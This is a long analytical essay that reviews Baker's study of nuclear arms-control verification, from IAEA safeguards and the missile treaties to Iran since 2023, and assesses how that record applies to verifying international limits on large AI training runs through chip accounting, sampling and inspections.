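Baker took the methods mainly from treaty texts and a 2019 safeguards textbook, and most of the track record from reports by the IAEA and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Baker compared a published list of weapons programmes with the IAEA's list of agreements in force to find out which states had pursued a bomb under which rules.

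These are good sources on how the system should work. However, Michael Rosenthal is the lead author of both the textbook and the history of the Additional Protocol talks that Baker used, so the sources are less independent than they look. Baker also bases some conclusions on the absence of reported cases. For example, none of the study's sources mentions a state trying to divert a significant amount of material from a facility under a standard agreement, and Baker concludes from this that no state has tried. This inference is reasonable for a country like Iraq, whose programme many people have investigated, but weaker for countries that nobody has examined closely.

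### Checking what a state declares

Most nuclear verification starts with a state's own report, which inspectors then test. The IAEA does this by checking each facility's accounts of the nuclear material that arrives, leaves and remains.

A report is useful even when it is false, because it commits the state to details that somebody can check. If Russia declares the number of missiles at each base, a visit to one base may be enough to prove a figure wrong, whereas disproving a single national total would require knowing about many bases. Baker also gives the example of Syria, whose atomic energy agency bought large amounts of the mineral barite between 2002 and 2006. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid. Syria had also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building that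 the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor.

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, its estimate of what one bomb requires, rather than account for every gram. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, for example, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Some critics think a bomb needs only an eighth to a half as much. Inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to discover a loss before the state could finish a weapon. Critics say that modern enrichment plants work too fast for these intervals.

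Many of the tools are simple. Inspectors count containers and tip them to feel whether they are heavy enough. They also use scales and radiation detectors, and send samples to laboratories. Precise measurements take time, so inspectors make them on a random sample. Suppose a state has taken material from a share *s* of the containers in a large store, and inspectors measure *n* of them. The chance that they pick only untouched containers is about (1 − *s*)^*n*, so the chance that they find at least one bad container is:

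1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

If a state has tampered with one container in ten, inspectors need 22 measurements for a 90 percent chance of detecting it. If it has tampered with one in a hundred, they need 230. But the state would then have to take ten times as much from each container to get the same total, and inspectors could detect that with a quick weighing. They therefore make rough checks on many containers and precise ones on a few. According to Baker, the IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90 to 95 percent for the most sensitive material. That figure applies only to material in declared facilities.

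Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor a store between visits. If a seal is intact and the video shows that nobody opened the store, they can rely on their last count instead of repeating it. Specialists call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". The host might tamper with the equipment, so inspectors also seal the cameras and test their detectors on reference materials. They compare the building with its declared floor plan to look for hidden rooms.

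When the figures do not match, the IAEA asks for an explanation and may count again. It can in principle report a state to the UN Security Council simply because it cannot verify compliance, but Baker finds that it usually waits for fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

### Two missiles that looked alike

American and Soviet negotiators used a similar approach for missiles. Under the INF and START treaties, each side declared where its missiles were and kept that information up to date. Mayhew and colleagues describe this as tracking each item from the day it enters the accounts until its owner destroys or converts it. The treaties allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year, so inspectors checked only a sample of the declared sites. They relied mostly on counting and tape measures.

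START I assigned an agreed number of warheads to each type of missile. New START had inspectors count the actual warheads under their soft covers, which was more accurate but required the host to open the missile. START I also made satellites more useful. As Glaser explains, either side could ask the other to display its mobile launchers in a particular area. The host then had to open the roofs of the shelters and park each launcher next to its shelter or halfway out.

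The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which Fujimoto and Benz describe, looked too alike to tell apart by counting and measuring. The Soviet Union was still making SS-25s at a factory in Votkinsk, so the United States needed to know that no SS-20s were leaving the factory with them.

Under the treaty's permanent monitoring arrangements, a team of 30 lived near such a factory and watched its perimeter without going inside. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a designated gate, where the monitors could measure it. According to Glaser, the monitors at Votkinsk used an industrial X-ray machine to confirm that the factory produced only the permitted missile, which carried a single warhead.

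The X-ray machine at the gate could not check missiles that had left the factory years earlier, but the neutron detector that Fujimoto and Benz mention could. Each device could catch missiles that the other missed, although neither would have detected an SS-20 in a secret warehouse. The negotiators of New START left out factory monitoring, reportedly because of its high cost and because it had not proved very useful.

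### Explosions and secret sites

Verifiers of a test ban can detect an explosion from far away, so they do not need declarations. The network built for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has about 300 sensors. Analysts locate an explosion much as they locate an earthquake, by comparing when its waves reach different stations. They can also use a model of the world's winds to trace radioactive particles back to a rough location. If the treaty took effect, inspectors could visit the site and drill for samples, but they would need approval from 30 of the 51 members of its executive council.

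No comparable network exists for finding secret nuclear plants. Baker concludes that the IAEA learns of them mainly from national intelligence agencies, which use satellites, spies and trade records. The IAEA has investigated undeclared facilities in four states. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on intelligence tips. In Iraq, it had special powers that the Security Council granted after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Baker found no state in which the IAEA's own routine procedures led it to a secret plant.

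Baker doubts the common account that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002, and is more persuaded by analysts who argue that American intelligence had already told the IAEA about them.

Inspectors contribute evidence that other governments will believe. A state can dismiss a rival's satellite photographs or call leaked documents forgeries, but it is harder to explain away uranium particles that inspectors have wiped from a surface with a cloth. The IAEA's ability to find secret plants still depends partly on intelligence from a few governments, whose agencies share it voluntarily and inconsistently.

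### What inspectors missed before 1991

Baker judges each system mainly by its false negatives, meaning violations that verifiers failed to detect. By this measure, Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements did badly outside declared facilities. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons as NPT members barred from having them. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria built secret facilities that inspectors working under these agreements did not find. The IAEA also failed to notice weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. Inspections gave early warning only in North Korea, where they showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

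None of the seven states acquired a bomb while still in the NPT, so Baker writes that IAEA safeguards have never completely failed. But inspections were only part of the reason. War stopped Iraq's programme, Israel bombed Syria's reactor, and North Korea left the treaty several years before it had a weapon.

The record at declared facilities is much better. Baker knows of no state that took a significant quantity of material from one. Iraq planned to do so after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but gave up when bombing by the American-led coalition accidentally destroyed equipment it needed. Several governments built secret plants instead, which suggests that safeguards deterred them from using the declared ones. Some may also have had too little declared material to be worth taking.

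Secret plants escaped because negotiators had not designed the standard agreement to find them. Baker collects four explanations from experts:

- Negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them.
- They thought that most states lacked the skill to build a complete set of nuclear plants without help.
- They believed that governments would not accept inspectors with the right to go almost anywhere.
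- The IAEA had no good method for finding secret plants.

Baker warns that the experts give little evidence for these explanations. The standard agreement did allow "special inspections" at other places, but in practice the IAEA reserved them for cases where it already had credible evidence of a violation. The agency did not carry one out in Syria even after Israel's attack, when news outlets were speculating that the building had held a reactor.

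### From Iraq to the Additional Protocol

In 1991, after the Gulf War, the IAEA found that Iraq had come close to making nuclear weapons. Some of the secret work had taken place in buildings next to the ones IAEA inspectors had been visiting. Discoveries in North Korea and South Africa around the same time added to the pressure for reform. South Africa had dismantled its own weapons and invited inspectors to go anywhere at any time, and the IAEA learned from this what it takes to check that a declaration is complete. But Baker finds that histories of the reform put far more weight on Iraq.

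The IAEA first reviewed its existing agreements and decided they already gave it some powers it had not been using. It began to ask for the designs of new facilities earlier and to take environmental samples. Wider powers required the Additional Protocol, under which a state also reports its uranium mines, its centrifuge factories and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice. With some qualifications, they can also take environmental samples anywhere in the country.

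Each state has to accept its own protocol, and many have not. Over half of the NPT's members without nuclear weapons had accepted one when Baker wrote. Most governments do not regard doing so as an obligation under the NPT. The reforms that needed no new ratification spread much faster.

Baker blames the original gap on fragile assumptions and an agreement too rigid to improve later. This seems partly unfair to the negotiators, because if governments in the early 1970s would not have accepted wider access, the choice was between an incomplete system and none. Baker also acknowledges that states could have used a more flexible agreement to weaken safeguards. The criticism fits the 1980s better. By then, states were used to inspections and bomb-making technology was easier to obtain, but the IAEA still had no better system for finding secret plants.

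### The stronger systems

Baker's main historical finding is that the strongest widely used verification system in each family of agreements has no known major failure. These systems are standard safeguards combined with an Additional Protocol, INF and START treaty verification, and the global network for detecting nuclear tests.

Iran is the only known case of a state that pursued nuclear weapons while applying an Additional Protocol. Inspectors used the protocol to take samples at three suspected sites and found particles of processed uranium at all of them. They learned of at least some of the sites through tips from other governments. Baker counts this as a successful detection but notes that nobody has established how long the inspectors arrived after the secret work took place. They may have found an old violation rather than one in progress. Protocols also helped uncover past experiments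 in South Korea and Egypt, which were small and not part of a weapons programme.

The absence of other cases does not mean the IAEA has cleared every other state. In its statement for 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements had undeclared material or activities.

The one serious allegation of secret cheating on the missile treaties came 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, when the United States accused Russia of developing and testing a banned missile. Russia had begun the work about five years earlier, but Baker tentatively judges American monitoring adequate because the tests continued for another two years and the missile may not have been recognisable as a violation until late in the programme. Five years after the accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet Union's pre-treaty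 stock of intermediate-range missiles.

However, Glaser notes that inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, so Russia started work on the missile after the inspectors had left. The United States must have detected the missile with national technical means and other intelligence. The case is therefore poor evidence for on-site inspections, which made the INF system stronger than earlier systems.

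There is no clear case of a state breaking a test ban. The main possible exception is a suspected nuclear explosion in 1979, known as the Vela incident after the American satellite that recorded a flash. The evidence is still mixed, and today's monitoring network did not yet exist. North Korea's six nuclear tests broke no test ban, because it had not signed the treaty, but the network detected all of them.

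### How much a few cases can prove

A perfect record means little if hardly anyone has tried to cheat. Let *m* be the chance that a system misses a violation, and suppose that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of catching *k* violations in a row is then (1 − *m*)^*k*. The highest miss rate still compatible with that record at the 95 percent level is the one at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

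*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

If states try three violations and verifiers catch them all, *m* is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63 percent. A system that missed violations at that rate would still catch all three one time in twenty. To bring the limit below 10 percent, verifiers would need to catch 29 violations without missing any.

Three attempts is more than any of these systems has faced, unless we count North Korea's tests.

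| System | Known attempts or tests | Caught | Highest miss rate compatible at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safeguards with an Additional Protocol | 1 (Iran) | 1 | 95% |
| INF, START I and New START | 1 (Russian missile) | 1 | 95% |
| Test-detection network | 6 (North Korea) | 6 | 39% |

The true miss rates could be far lower than these limits. The record is simply too short to show it.

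Undiscovered violations are a bigger problem, because the calculation leaves them out. If we learn of attempts mainly when verifiers catch them, nearly all known attempts will be ones that were caught, however bad the system is. North Korea's tests are better evidence, because the government announced them and outsiders could compare the announcements with the sensor data. But North Korea was not trying to hide its tests, and a state that wanted to test in secret would probably choose a smaller explosion.

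Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear secrets remain. States that want a bomb for deterrence or prestige have to let others know about it, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. But Israel and South Africa were slow to announce their weapons, and a state that is still years from a bomb has good reason to keep quiet. New leaders may also take a long time to come to power. In *Syria*, Farrey (2026), speaking for Britain, told the IAEA's board that Syria's government had taken significant steps to address the legacy of the Assad regime and help settle safeguards questions that had been open for fifteen years.

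Baker's focus on the "strongest" systems also makes the record look better than it is. When verifiers miss something important, governments usually strengthen the rules, and the failure then counts against the older system. The Additional Protocol began with a clean record because Iraq's deception took place under the system before it. If a state under the protocol built a secret plant and the IAEA missed it, governments might add new powers, and the strengthened system would also begin with a clean record.

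The small number of attempts to cheat may itself be a success of verification, if states held back because they expected to be caught. Baker treats it as some evidence that governments thought the verification systems were reliable. But most NPT members have never shown signs of wanting a bomb, and Washington and Moscow sometimes agreed to limits that suited them anyway. The record supports the claim that states can build and accept these systems and that the systems sometimes catch cheating, but it is not enough to estimate how often they do.

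### What governments demanded

Baker finds that negotiators had to satisfy many demands besides catching cheats, and secrecy was one of the most persistent. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the talks that led to the 1972 agreements because it feared espionage. Governments with advanced industries also worried about commercial spying, and Japan pressed for especially strict rules on what IAEA inspectors could disclose. Hosts therefore escort inspectors and check their equipment, and some cameras record without sending live pictures out of the facility. In 1998 the IAEA reported no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970.

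Arms control inspectors work under tighter rules because they come close to weapons. Mayhew and colleagues explain that an inspection protocol usually forbids whatever it does not explicitly allow. They add that detailed information about where missiles are can help an enemy target them as well as help inspectors count them. START I even let either side suspend almost the whole verification system while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis, when the other side would most want information. Neither side wanted to reveal where its forces had gone when it most feared an attack.

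Cost and disruption were also constant concerns. Major uranium producers opposed safeguards on mines, and developing countries worried that new inspections would take money from technical assistance. American military services complained that START inspections interrupted their work. Mayhew and colleagues say that cost was the main reason Washington and Moscow replaced START I instead of extending it. The replacement, New START, reduced the types of inspection from twelve to two.

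The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, which is small by the standards of military spending. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, has told the Security Council that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in one year and visited over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That averages about ten days per facility. Governments also have to count the cost of interrupting work at the sites, which the IAEA's budget excludes.

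Many governments saw inspection as a threat to their sovereignty. In the early years they would have found short-notice visits unacceptable, although such visits later became routine. States also raised practical objections during the Additional Protocol talks. Some pointed out that the officials who escort inspectors might need time to get permission to enter a building. Others said the proposals would require new national laws, although one expert who reviewed Baker's study doubted that this was a major obstacle.

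States without nuclear weapons also feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. To reassure them, states with nuclear weapons offered to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants. Domestic politics also affected verification. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, recalls that the treaty's inspections made exchanging missile test data unnecessary, but that some American senators insisted on keeping the exchange because it had been so important under START I.

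The results were compromises, and states often accepted more intrusive checks only after living with milder ones. The IAEA's first safeguards covered research reactors, and during the 1960s it extended them to other declared facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union first relied on satellites alone and later added inspections. This sequence fits Baker's view that experience made inspections more acceptable, but the end of the Cold War also made the inspections of 1987 and 1991 easier to accept, for reasons that had little to do with experience.

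Baker sometimes infers what negotiators wanted from what they agreed to, for example by treating the thoroughness of the finished systems as evidence that negotiators cared about effectiveness. This is plausible, but a reader cannot tell from a treaty's text how strongly each government felt or what it would have accepted instead. These findings are most useful as a list of objections that negotiators should expect.

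### New START and Iran since 2023

Baker's study came out in 2023, soon after Russia suspended its participation in New START. It cites an American statement that Russia had complied with the treaty in every year since it took effect, and correctly distinguishes the suspension from secret cheating. But the suspension also shows that the count of missed violations leaves out a lot. The pandemic had already ended the treaty's inspections, although the IAEA kept working throughout, and Mayhew and colleagues report that nothing replaced the treaty when it expired in 2026.

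The INF Treaty also ended after the cheating had become known. Mayhew and colleagues partly blame the two governments' failure to make full use of the joint commission for settling such disputes. They advise states to raise suspicions early and in private, because positions harden once an accusation is public. A verification system can detect cheating very well and still collapse when one side no longer wants it, and neither treaty ended because monitors had missed a violation.

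In Iran, the IAEA lost access in stages. In June 2022, Iran removed the cameras and other equipment the agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and would not be able to restore it. Inspectors kept checking declared material until 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

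Iran passed a law suspending cooperation that July, but agreed in September on procedures for resuming inspections. The IAEA (2025) said in November that inspectors were back at many facilities undamaged by the attacks. The next day, the agency's board passed another resolution on Iran, and Iran declared the September agreement over. In February 2026, Iran told the IAEA that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to PBS. A new war began at the end of that month.

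Before the 2025 attacks, Iran had about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. At that level it would contain roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. Bomb makers usually want about 90 percent, but most of the enrichment work is done by 60 percent. By June 2026 the IAEA had been unable to verify this material for nearly a year, and it called verification long overdue by its normal standards (The Korea Times, 2026). The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, told the IAEA's board in September that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about the uranium and Iran's capacity to enrich it.

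Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but have not reached any other facility since. In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This does not prove that Iran has diverted anything, as Tabnak's Persian version of the report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), notes.

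This weakens what had been the best part of the safeguards record. Baker could cite an IAEA statement that Iran's declared material had remained in peaceful use, but the agency can no longer say so. We cannot count Iran as either a success or a failure for safeguards on declared material until inspectors find out what happened to the uranium.

The case also shows how slowly action can follow detection. On 12 June 2025, the day before the first attack, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing since 2019 to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. This material appears to be the same uranium traces that Baker counts as a success for the Additional Protocol. The board reported Iran to the Security Council only in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that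 Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any action by the Council.

Iran's experience may also make other governments more reluctant to accept inspections. Israel and the United States bombed facilities that Iran had declared to the IAEA. We do not know whether they used information from inspections to choose their targets, and both had other ways to find large nuclear plants. But a government that fears attack may now hesitate to tell inspectors where its most valuable equipment is.

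## Applying the nuclear record to AI chips

Baker concludes from the nuclear record that, if states and companies make certain preparations, the main foreseeable difficulties of verifying one kind of AI agreement would be no worse than those already overcome in some nuclear verification system. Without those preparations, Baker expects the problems to be harder than those nuclear negotiators solved.

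### The argument

Baker considers only rules on training AI models with very large numbers of specialised chips. For example, a few leading countries could agree that an independent safety auditor must approve any training run above a certain amount of computing power. Chips are easier to track than algorithms or data, the other main sources of progress in AI, but such rules would not cover models that need only a few chips to train.

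To check compliance with such a rule, states would require advanced chips to have built-in features that help inspectors, such as a log of the chip's activity that shows any tampering. Baker takes this technology from Shavit's proposal. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are and whether anyone has altered them. Nuclear experience with accounting and inspections would help with both.

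Baker then uses the nuclear negotiations to predict what states would object to. Baker identifies eleven pressures on nuclear negotiators and sets six aside, either because they seem less likely to cause serious trouble or because the preparations already deal with them. For example, inspectors could protect privacy by visiting data centres, not people's homes. The other five amount to three difficulties: secrecy and security, direct costs, and cultural and legal barriers.

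Baker sets aside industrial competitiveness too quickly. Baker suggests that members of an AI treaty could stay competitive through joint export controls and technical collaboration. Export controls might protect members from outside competitors, but if the United States and China both joined, their companies would still compete with each other. Each government would want to know that inspections slowed the other's companies as much as its own.

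The last step is to match each remaining difficulty to a nuclear system that coped with something similar or worse. One difficulty is secrecy. An AI treaty might require states to disclose where their data centres are, but nearly all states tell the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and Washington and Moscow told each other where their missile bases were. Companies might also dislike having foreign inspectors near their chips, even if the inspectors could not read the data on them. But states have let inspectors and cameras near centrifuges whose designs they wanted to protect, and Washington and Moscow let each other's inspectors stand next to covered warheads.

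Since 2023, the bombing of Iran's declared nuclear sites has given governments a new reason to keep quiet about valuable facilities. However, outsiders already know where many of the largest data centres are, so declaring those sites would reveal little. For example, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, places xAI's two main data centres in Memphis and estimates their computing power.

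To address cultural and legal barriers, Baker proposes starting small, as the IAEA and the two superpowers did. The nuclear record also suggests that improvements come more easily when a majority vote can approve them. IAEA members could approve new inspection technology this way, but the Additional Protocol needed each state's acceptance and spread much more slowly.

Engineers therefore need to develop chip-verification methods that protect private data, resist sabotage and do not cost too much. Governments need to set up a first verification system that may be incomplete but has flexible rules and scalable methods, so that it is easy to strengthen later. For instance, an AI inspection body that could update its list of regulated chips by vote would not need a new treaty for every new chip.

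### Keeping accounts of chips

An appendix to Baker's study describes how inspectors could keep accounts of AI chips, mostly with methods borrowed from nuclear verification. Baker presents the scheme to show that such a system is possible, not as a policy suggestion.

States would report the location and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip, as well as the machines that make such chips. They would keep the most powerful chips in declared factories, data centres, stores and disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. They would also preserve the chips' built-in features. Inspectors would look for large numbers of chips in undeclared places and large numbers of altered chips in declared ones.

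| How a state might cheat | How inspectors could detect it |
|---|---|
| Make more chips than it reports | Meters on chip-making machines; records of the materials a factory buys; monitors at the factory's exits |
| Build a secret chip factory | Satellites; sales records of equipment suppliers; challenge inspections |
| Remove chips from a declared data centre | Requests to see randomly chosen chips; cameras |
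| Steal chips in transit | Cameras and satellite positioning on vehicles; checks at the destination |
| Pretend to destroy old chips | Inspectors who watch the destruction, or a storage period long enough to make the chips obsolete |
| Hide chips in a declared data centre | Counts in server rooms; comparison of the building with its floor plan; inspectors at the exits |
| Run a secret data centre | Satellites; sales records for data centre equipment; challenge inspections |
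| Alter chips to defeat their built-in features | Close examination of randomly chosen chips; cameras |

The scheme owes much to the IAEA, even in some of its details. Baker suggests requiring a site to hold each chip for a minimum period after receiving it, much as some nuclear plants must keep material available for inspection. Otherwise, a data centre operator who could not show inspectors a chip might claim to have shipped it out the day before.

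Baker counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips and three against tampering, and tentatively considers the system highly reliable. But layers can share a weakness, so the count is less reassuring than it sounds. Satellites, sales records and challenge inspections all have to help find a secret data centre, and an inspector can demand a visit only after something has raised suspicion. Finding secret sites is also the weakest part of the nuclear record, since the IAEA has mostly relied on intelligence tips to do it.

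Monitors at factory exits also have a short history. The United States and the Soviet Union used them at only three missile factories, and New START dropped them. They would be reasonable to try at chip factories, which are few and make small goods, but the missile treaties don't show that the monitors would work well there.

Almost all AI chips come from a single company in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, whereas many countries have uranium and several have learned to enrich it. This concentration makes verification easier, because a secret factory for advanced chips is much less plausible than a secret centrifuge plant. A state that wanted to cheat would more likely smuggle legally made chips or leave some of the chips it already owned off its first declaration.

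### How many chips inspectors must examine

Inspectors could not examine every chip, so Baker calculates how large a random sample they would need. The reasoning is the same as for containers of nuclear material, but Baker starts from the desired chance of detection, solves for the number of checks in one round, and multiplies by the number of rounds a year:

*n* = *F* × ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

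- *n* is the number of chip examinations a year.
- *F* is the number of rounds of examination a year.
- *p* is the desired probability of finding at least one bad chip in a round.
- *M* is the number of chips that a serious violation requires.
- *N* is the total number of chips from which inspectors draw their sample.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

Baker deliberately chose a very high figure for the world's stock, *N* = 2.5 billion. With *M* = 10,000, *p* = 0.9 and *F* = 1, the share *M*/*N* is 0.000004. The numerator is ln(0.1), or about −2.303, and the denominator is about −0.000004, so inspectors would need to examine about 576,000 chips a year, or one in every 4,300.

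The actual stock is much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. If we treat these as 20 million separate chips, *M*/*N* is 0.0005 and inspectors need only about 4,600 examinations a year.

This is a rough figure, because inspectors would count chips, not computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines a chip's H100-equivalent as the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second divided by the H100's number. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so a violator would need only about 4,300 of them to match 10,000 H100s. Most estimates in the database also have a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

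The stock is also growing fast. Total capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. At that rate, it would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and inspectors would need about 12,000 examinations. Five years of such growth from the end of 2025 would bring the total close to Baker's 2.5 billion, although the number of physical chips would probably be lower because chips are becoming more powerful.

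The number of chips a violation requires matters just as much as the total stock. For a 90 percent chance of detection, inspectors need very nearly *n* = 2.3 × *F* × *N*/*M* examinations, so they need ten times as many when a violation takes a tenth as many chips.

| Chips needed for a violation (*M*) | Examinations a year, 20 million chips | Examinations a year, 2.5 billion chips |
|---|---|---|
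| 100,000 | 460 | 58,000 |
| 10,000 | 4,600 | 576,000 |
| 1,000 | 46,000 | 5.8 million |
| 100 | 460,000 | 58 million |

Baker assumes that a violation would take between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year. He refers to PaLM, a language model that Google trained in 2022 with about 6,000 chips over two months, but that is only 1,000 chips for a year, a tenth of his lower figure. Inspectors would have to check chips every two months to catch such a run while it was happening. With *M* = 6,000 and *F* = 6, they would have to make about 46,000 examinations a year from a stock of 20 million chips.

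The calculation therefore depends on total chip-time, so a violator gains nothing by using more chips for a shorter time, as long as inspectors come often enough. The largest AI supercomputers now contain more than 100,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), so inspectors could check compliance with a rule on the very largest training runs with a few hundred examinations a year. A rule that also covered runs the size of PaLM's would require about a hundred times as many.

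Better algorithms will make rules more expensive to verify. Ho and colleagues cite a tenfold fall every two years in the computing power needed for a given result. If that continues while the stock grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, the number of examinations would rise nearly 70 times in two years, from 4,600 to about 310,000.

The formula also depends on inspectors recognising an altered chip whenever they examine one. If they recognised only one in ten, they would need ten times as many examinations. Nuclear inspectors can weigh a container or measure its radiation, but nobody yet has comparable experience in detecting whether a state has secretly modified a chip.

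Sampling declared chips can show that one has gone missing, because the operator cannot produce it, but it cannot reveal chips that a state never declared. If a government keeps 10,000 chips off the register, inspectors can examine every registered chip without finding any of them.

The first declaration would therefore be the hardest to check, especially in a country that has been buying chips through smugglers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates by colleagues who worked separately. One added up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and access to Western cloud services, and arrived at 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much computing China's AI industry needs and arrived at 2.8 million. The article acknowledges that the agreement may be luck. The second estimate assumes that 20 percent of China's chips are working at any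 moment, and the article's plausible range of 10 to 30 percent would give a total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. An estimate that imprecise could not reveal a secret stock of 10,000 chips.

The IAEA faced a similar problem in South Africa, but it had the government's full cooperation. Inspectors under an AI treaty could not count on such cooperation, so a register of chips would be more reliable if it began before states had a strong reason to hide them.

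### What inspections would cost

Baker compares the number of inspections that AI chips might require with the number the IAEA carries out under nuclear safeguards. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. When Baker wrote, estimates of the number of large data centres worldwide ranged from 100 to 1,000, and fewer would have had advanced AI chips. Inspectors could therefore visit each data centre with such chips several times a year without exceeding the IAEA's total.

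The second comparison is the number of items examined. The IAEA checked about 25,000 seals a year, and Baker estimates that its inspectors examined another 140,000 items when taking inventories. For a world with 2.5 billion chips, Baker's range of 58,000 to 580,000 examinations is about a third to three and a half times the IAEA's total of roughly 165,000.

The third comparison is of production lost to inspections. Sales of nuclear energy make up about 0.4 percent of annual gross world product. If inspections stop the average nuclear plant for two days a year, the loss is 0.4 percent × 2/365, or about 0.002 percent of gross world product.

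For AI, Baker assumes that inspectors examine 0.023 percent of all chips each year, and that each examination puts 100 chips out of use for a day. Baker also assumes, very cautiously, that AI chips account for all of world product. Inspections would then reduce world product by 0.023 percent × 100/365, or about 0.006 percent, which is three times the nuclear figure. The total number of chips barely affects this result, because the sample grows in proportion to the stock.

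If a violation requires 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, the loss rises to 0.06 percent, about thirty times the nuclear figure. But Baker assumes that chips account for a far larger share of world product than they probably do. Epoch AI puts spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026 at nearly 1 percent of world product. If chips also accounted for 1 percent of output, the loss would be about 0.0006 percent even with the smaller violation. On these assumptions, lost computing time is unlikely to make an AI treaty unaffordable.

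Other assumptions are weaker. Baker guessed the figure of two lost days at nuclear plants from IAEA descriptions of inventories, which can occupy up to ten inspectors for one or two weeks at a large plant. The figure of 100 idle chips is also a guess. Thousands of chips work together in a large training run, so removing one might interrupt many more than 100, although operators could schedule checks to coincide with maintenance.

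The estimate also leaves out some potentially large costs. Baker assumes that inspectors can check a factory's output without stopping production, and warns that costs could otherwise be much higher. Baker also gives no figure for the cost of adding verification features to chips or for any computing power the features use up, saying only that research and narrow rules could "theoretically" keep both low enough.

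Even if the comparison is accurate, states may not accept the costs of inspections for AI. Governments accepted them for nuclear weapons because they feared those weapons. Baker concedes that governments are probably less willing to do so for AI, since AI security is a lower priority for them, but thinks this could change as the risks become more pressing.

### Can one system bear every difficulty?

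Under Baker's definition of a manageable difficulty, the precedent for each difficulty can come from a different nuclear system. An AI treaty would have to handle all the difficulties at once.

Baker's cost comparison uses the IAEA's 2,900 inspections a year, most at civil plants. The strongest examples of states tolerating inspectors near their secrets come from the missile treaties, which allowed 10 to 28 inspections a year. The great powers might accept thousands of inspections a year if they regard their data centres as ordinary industrial sites, but the nuclear record supports only a few dozen if they consider them as sensitive as missile bases.

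The sampling formula may not work if inspectors make only a few dozen visits. It requires inspectors to draw chips from the whole stock, but a violator could keep all the altered chips in one building. If a country has 200 large data centres and inspectors visit 28 of them at random each year, they have a 14 percent chance that year of visiting the one with the altered chips, however many chips they examine at each site.

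Solving one difficulty can also make another worse. Companies could protect their secrets by giving inspectors readings from sealed equipment instead of access to the chips. But somebody would have to pay for the equipment, and both sides would have to trust it.

The best defence of Baker's argument is that the IAEA has faced all three difficulties at once. Its inspectors work near sensitive centrifuges, carry out thousands of inspections a year and operate in nearly every country. This shows that one system can handle all three, at least in countries that have given up the weapon in question. The nuclear powers, however, offered the IAEA access to commercial plants and excluded their weapons programmes. A treaty limiting the leading AI developers would cover the facilities that the United States and China most want to protect, and the IAEA has no comparable experience.

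### How chips differ from uranium

Baker sees no obvious equivalent in AI for the uranium particles that revealed undeclared work in Iran. A data centre uses electricity and gives off heat only while it is running, and an empty building would not show what its chips had computed.

Even a working data centre may be hard to notice. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025 for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 11 megawatts, which a factory might also use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often this kind of detection would raise false alarms.

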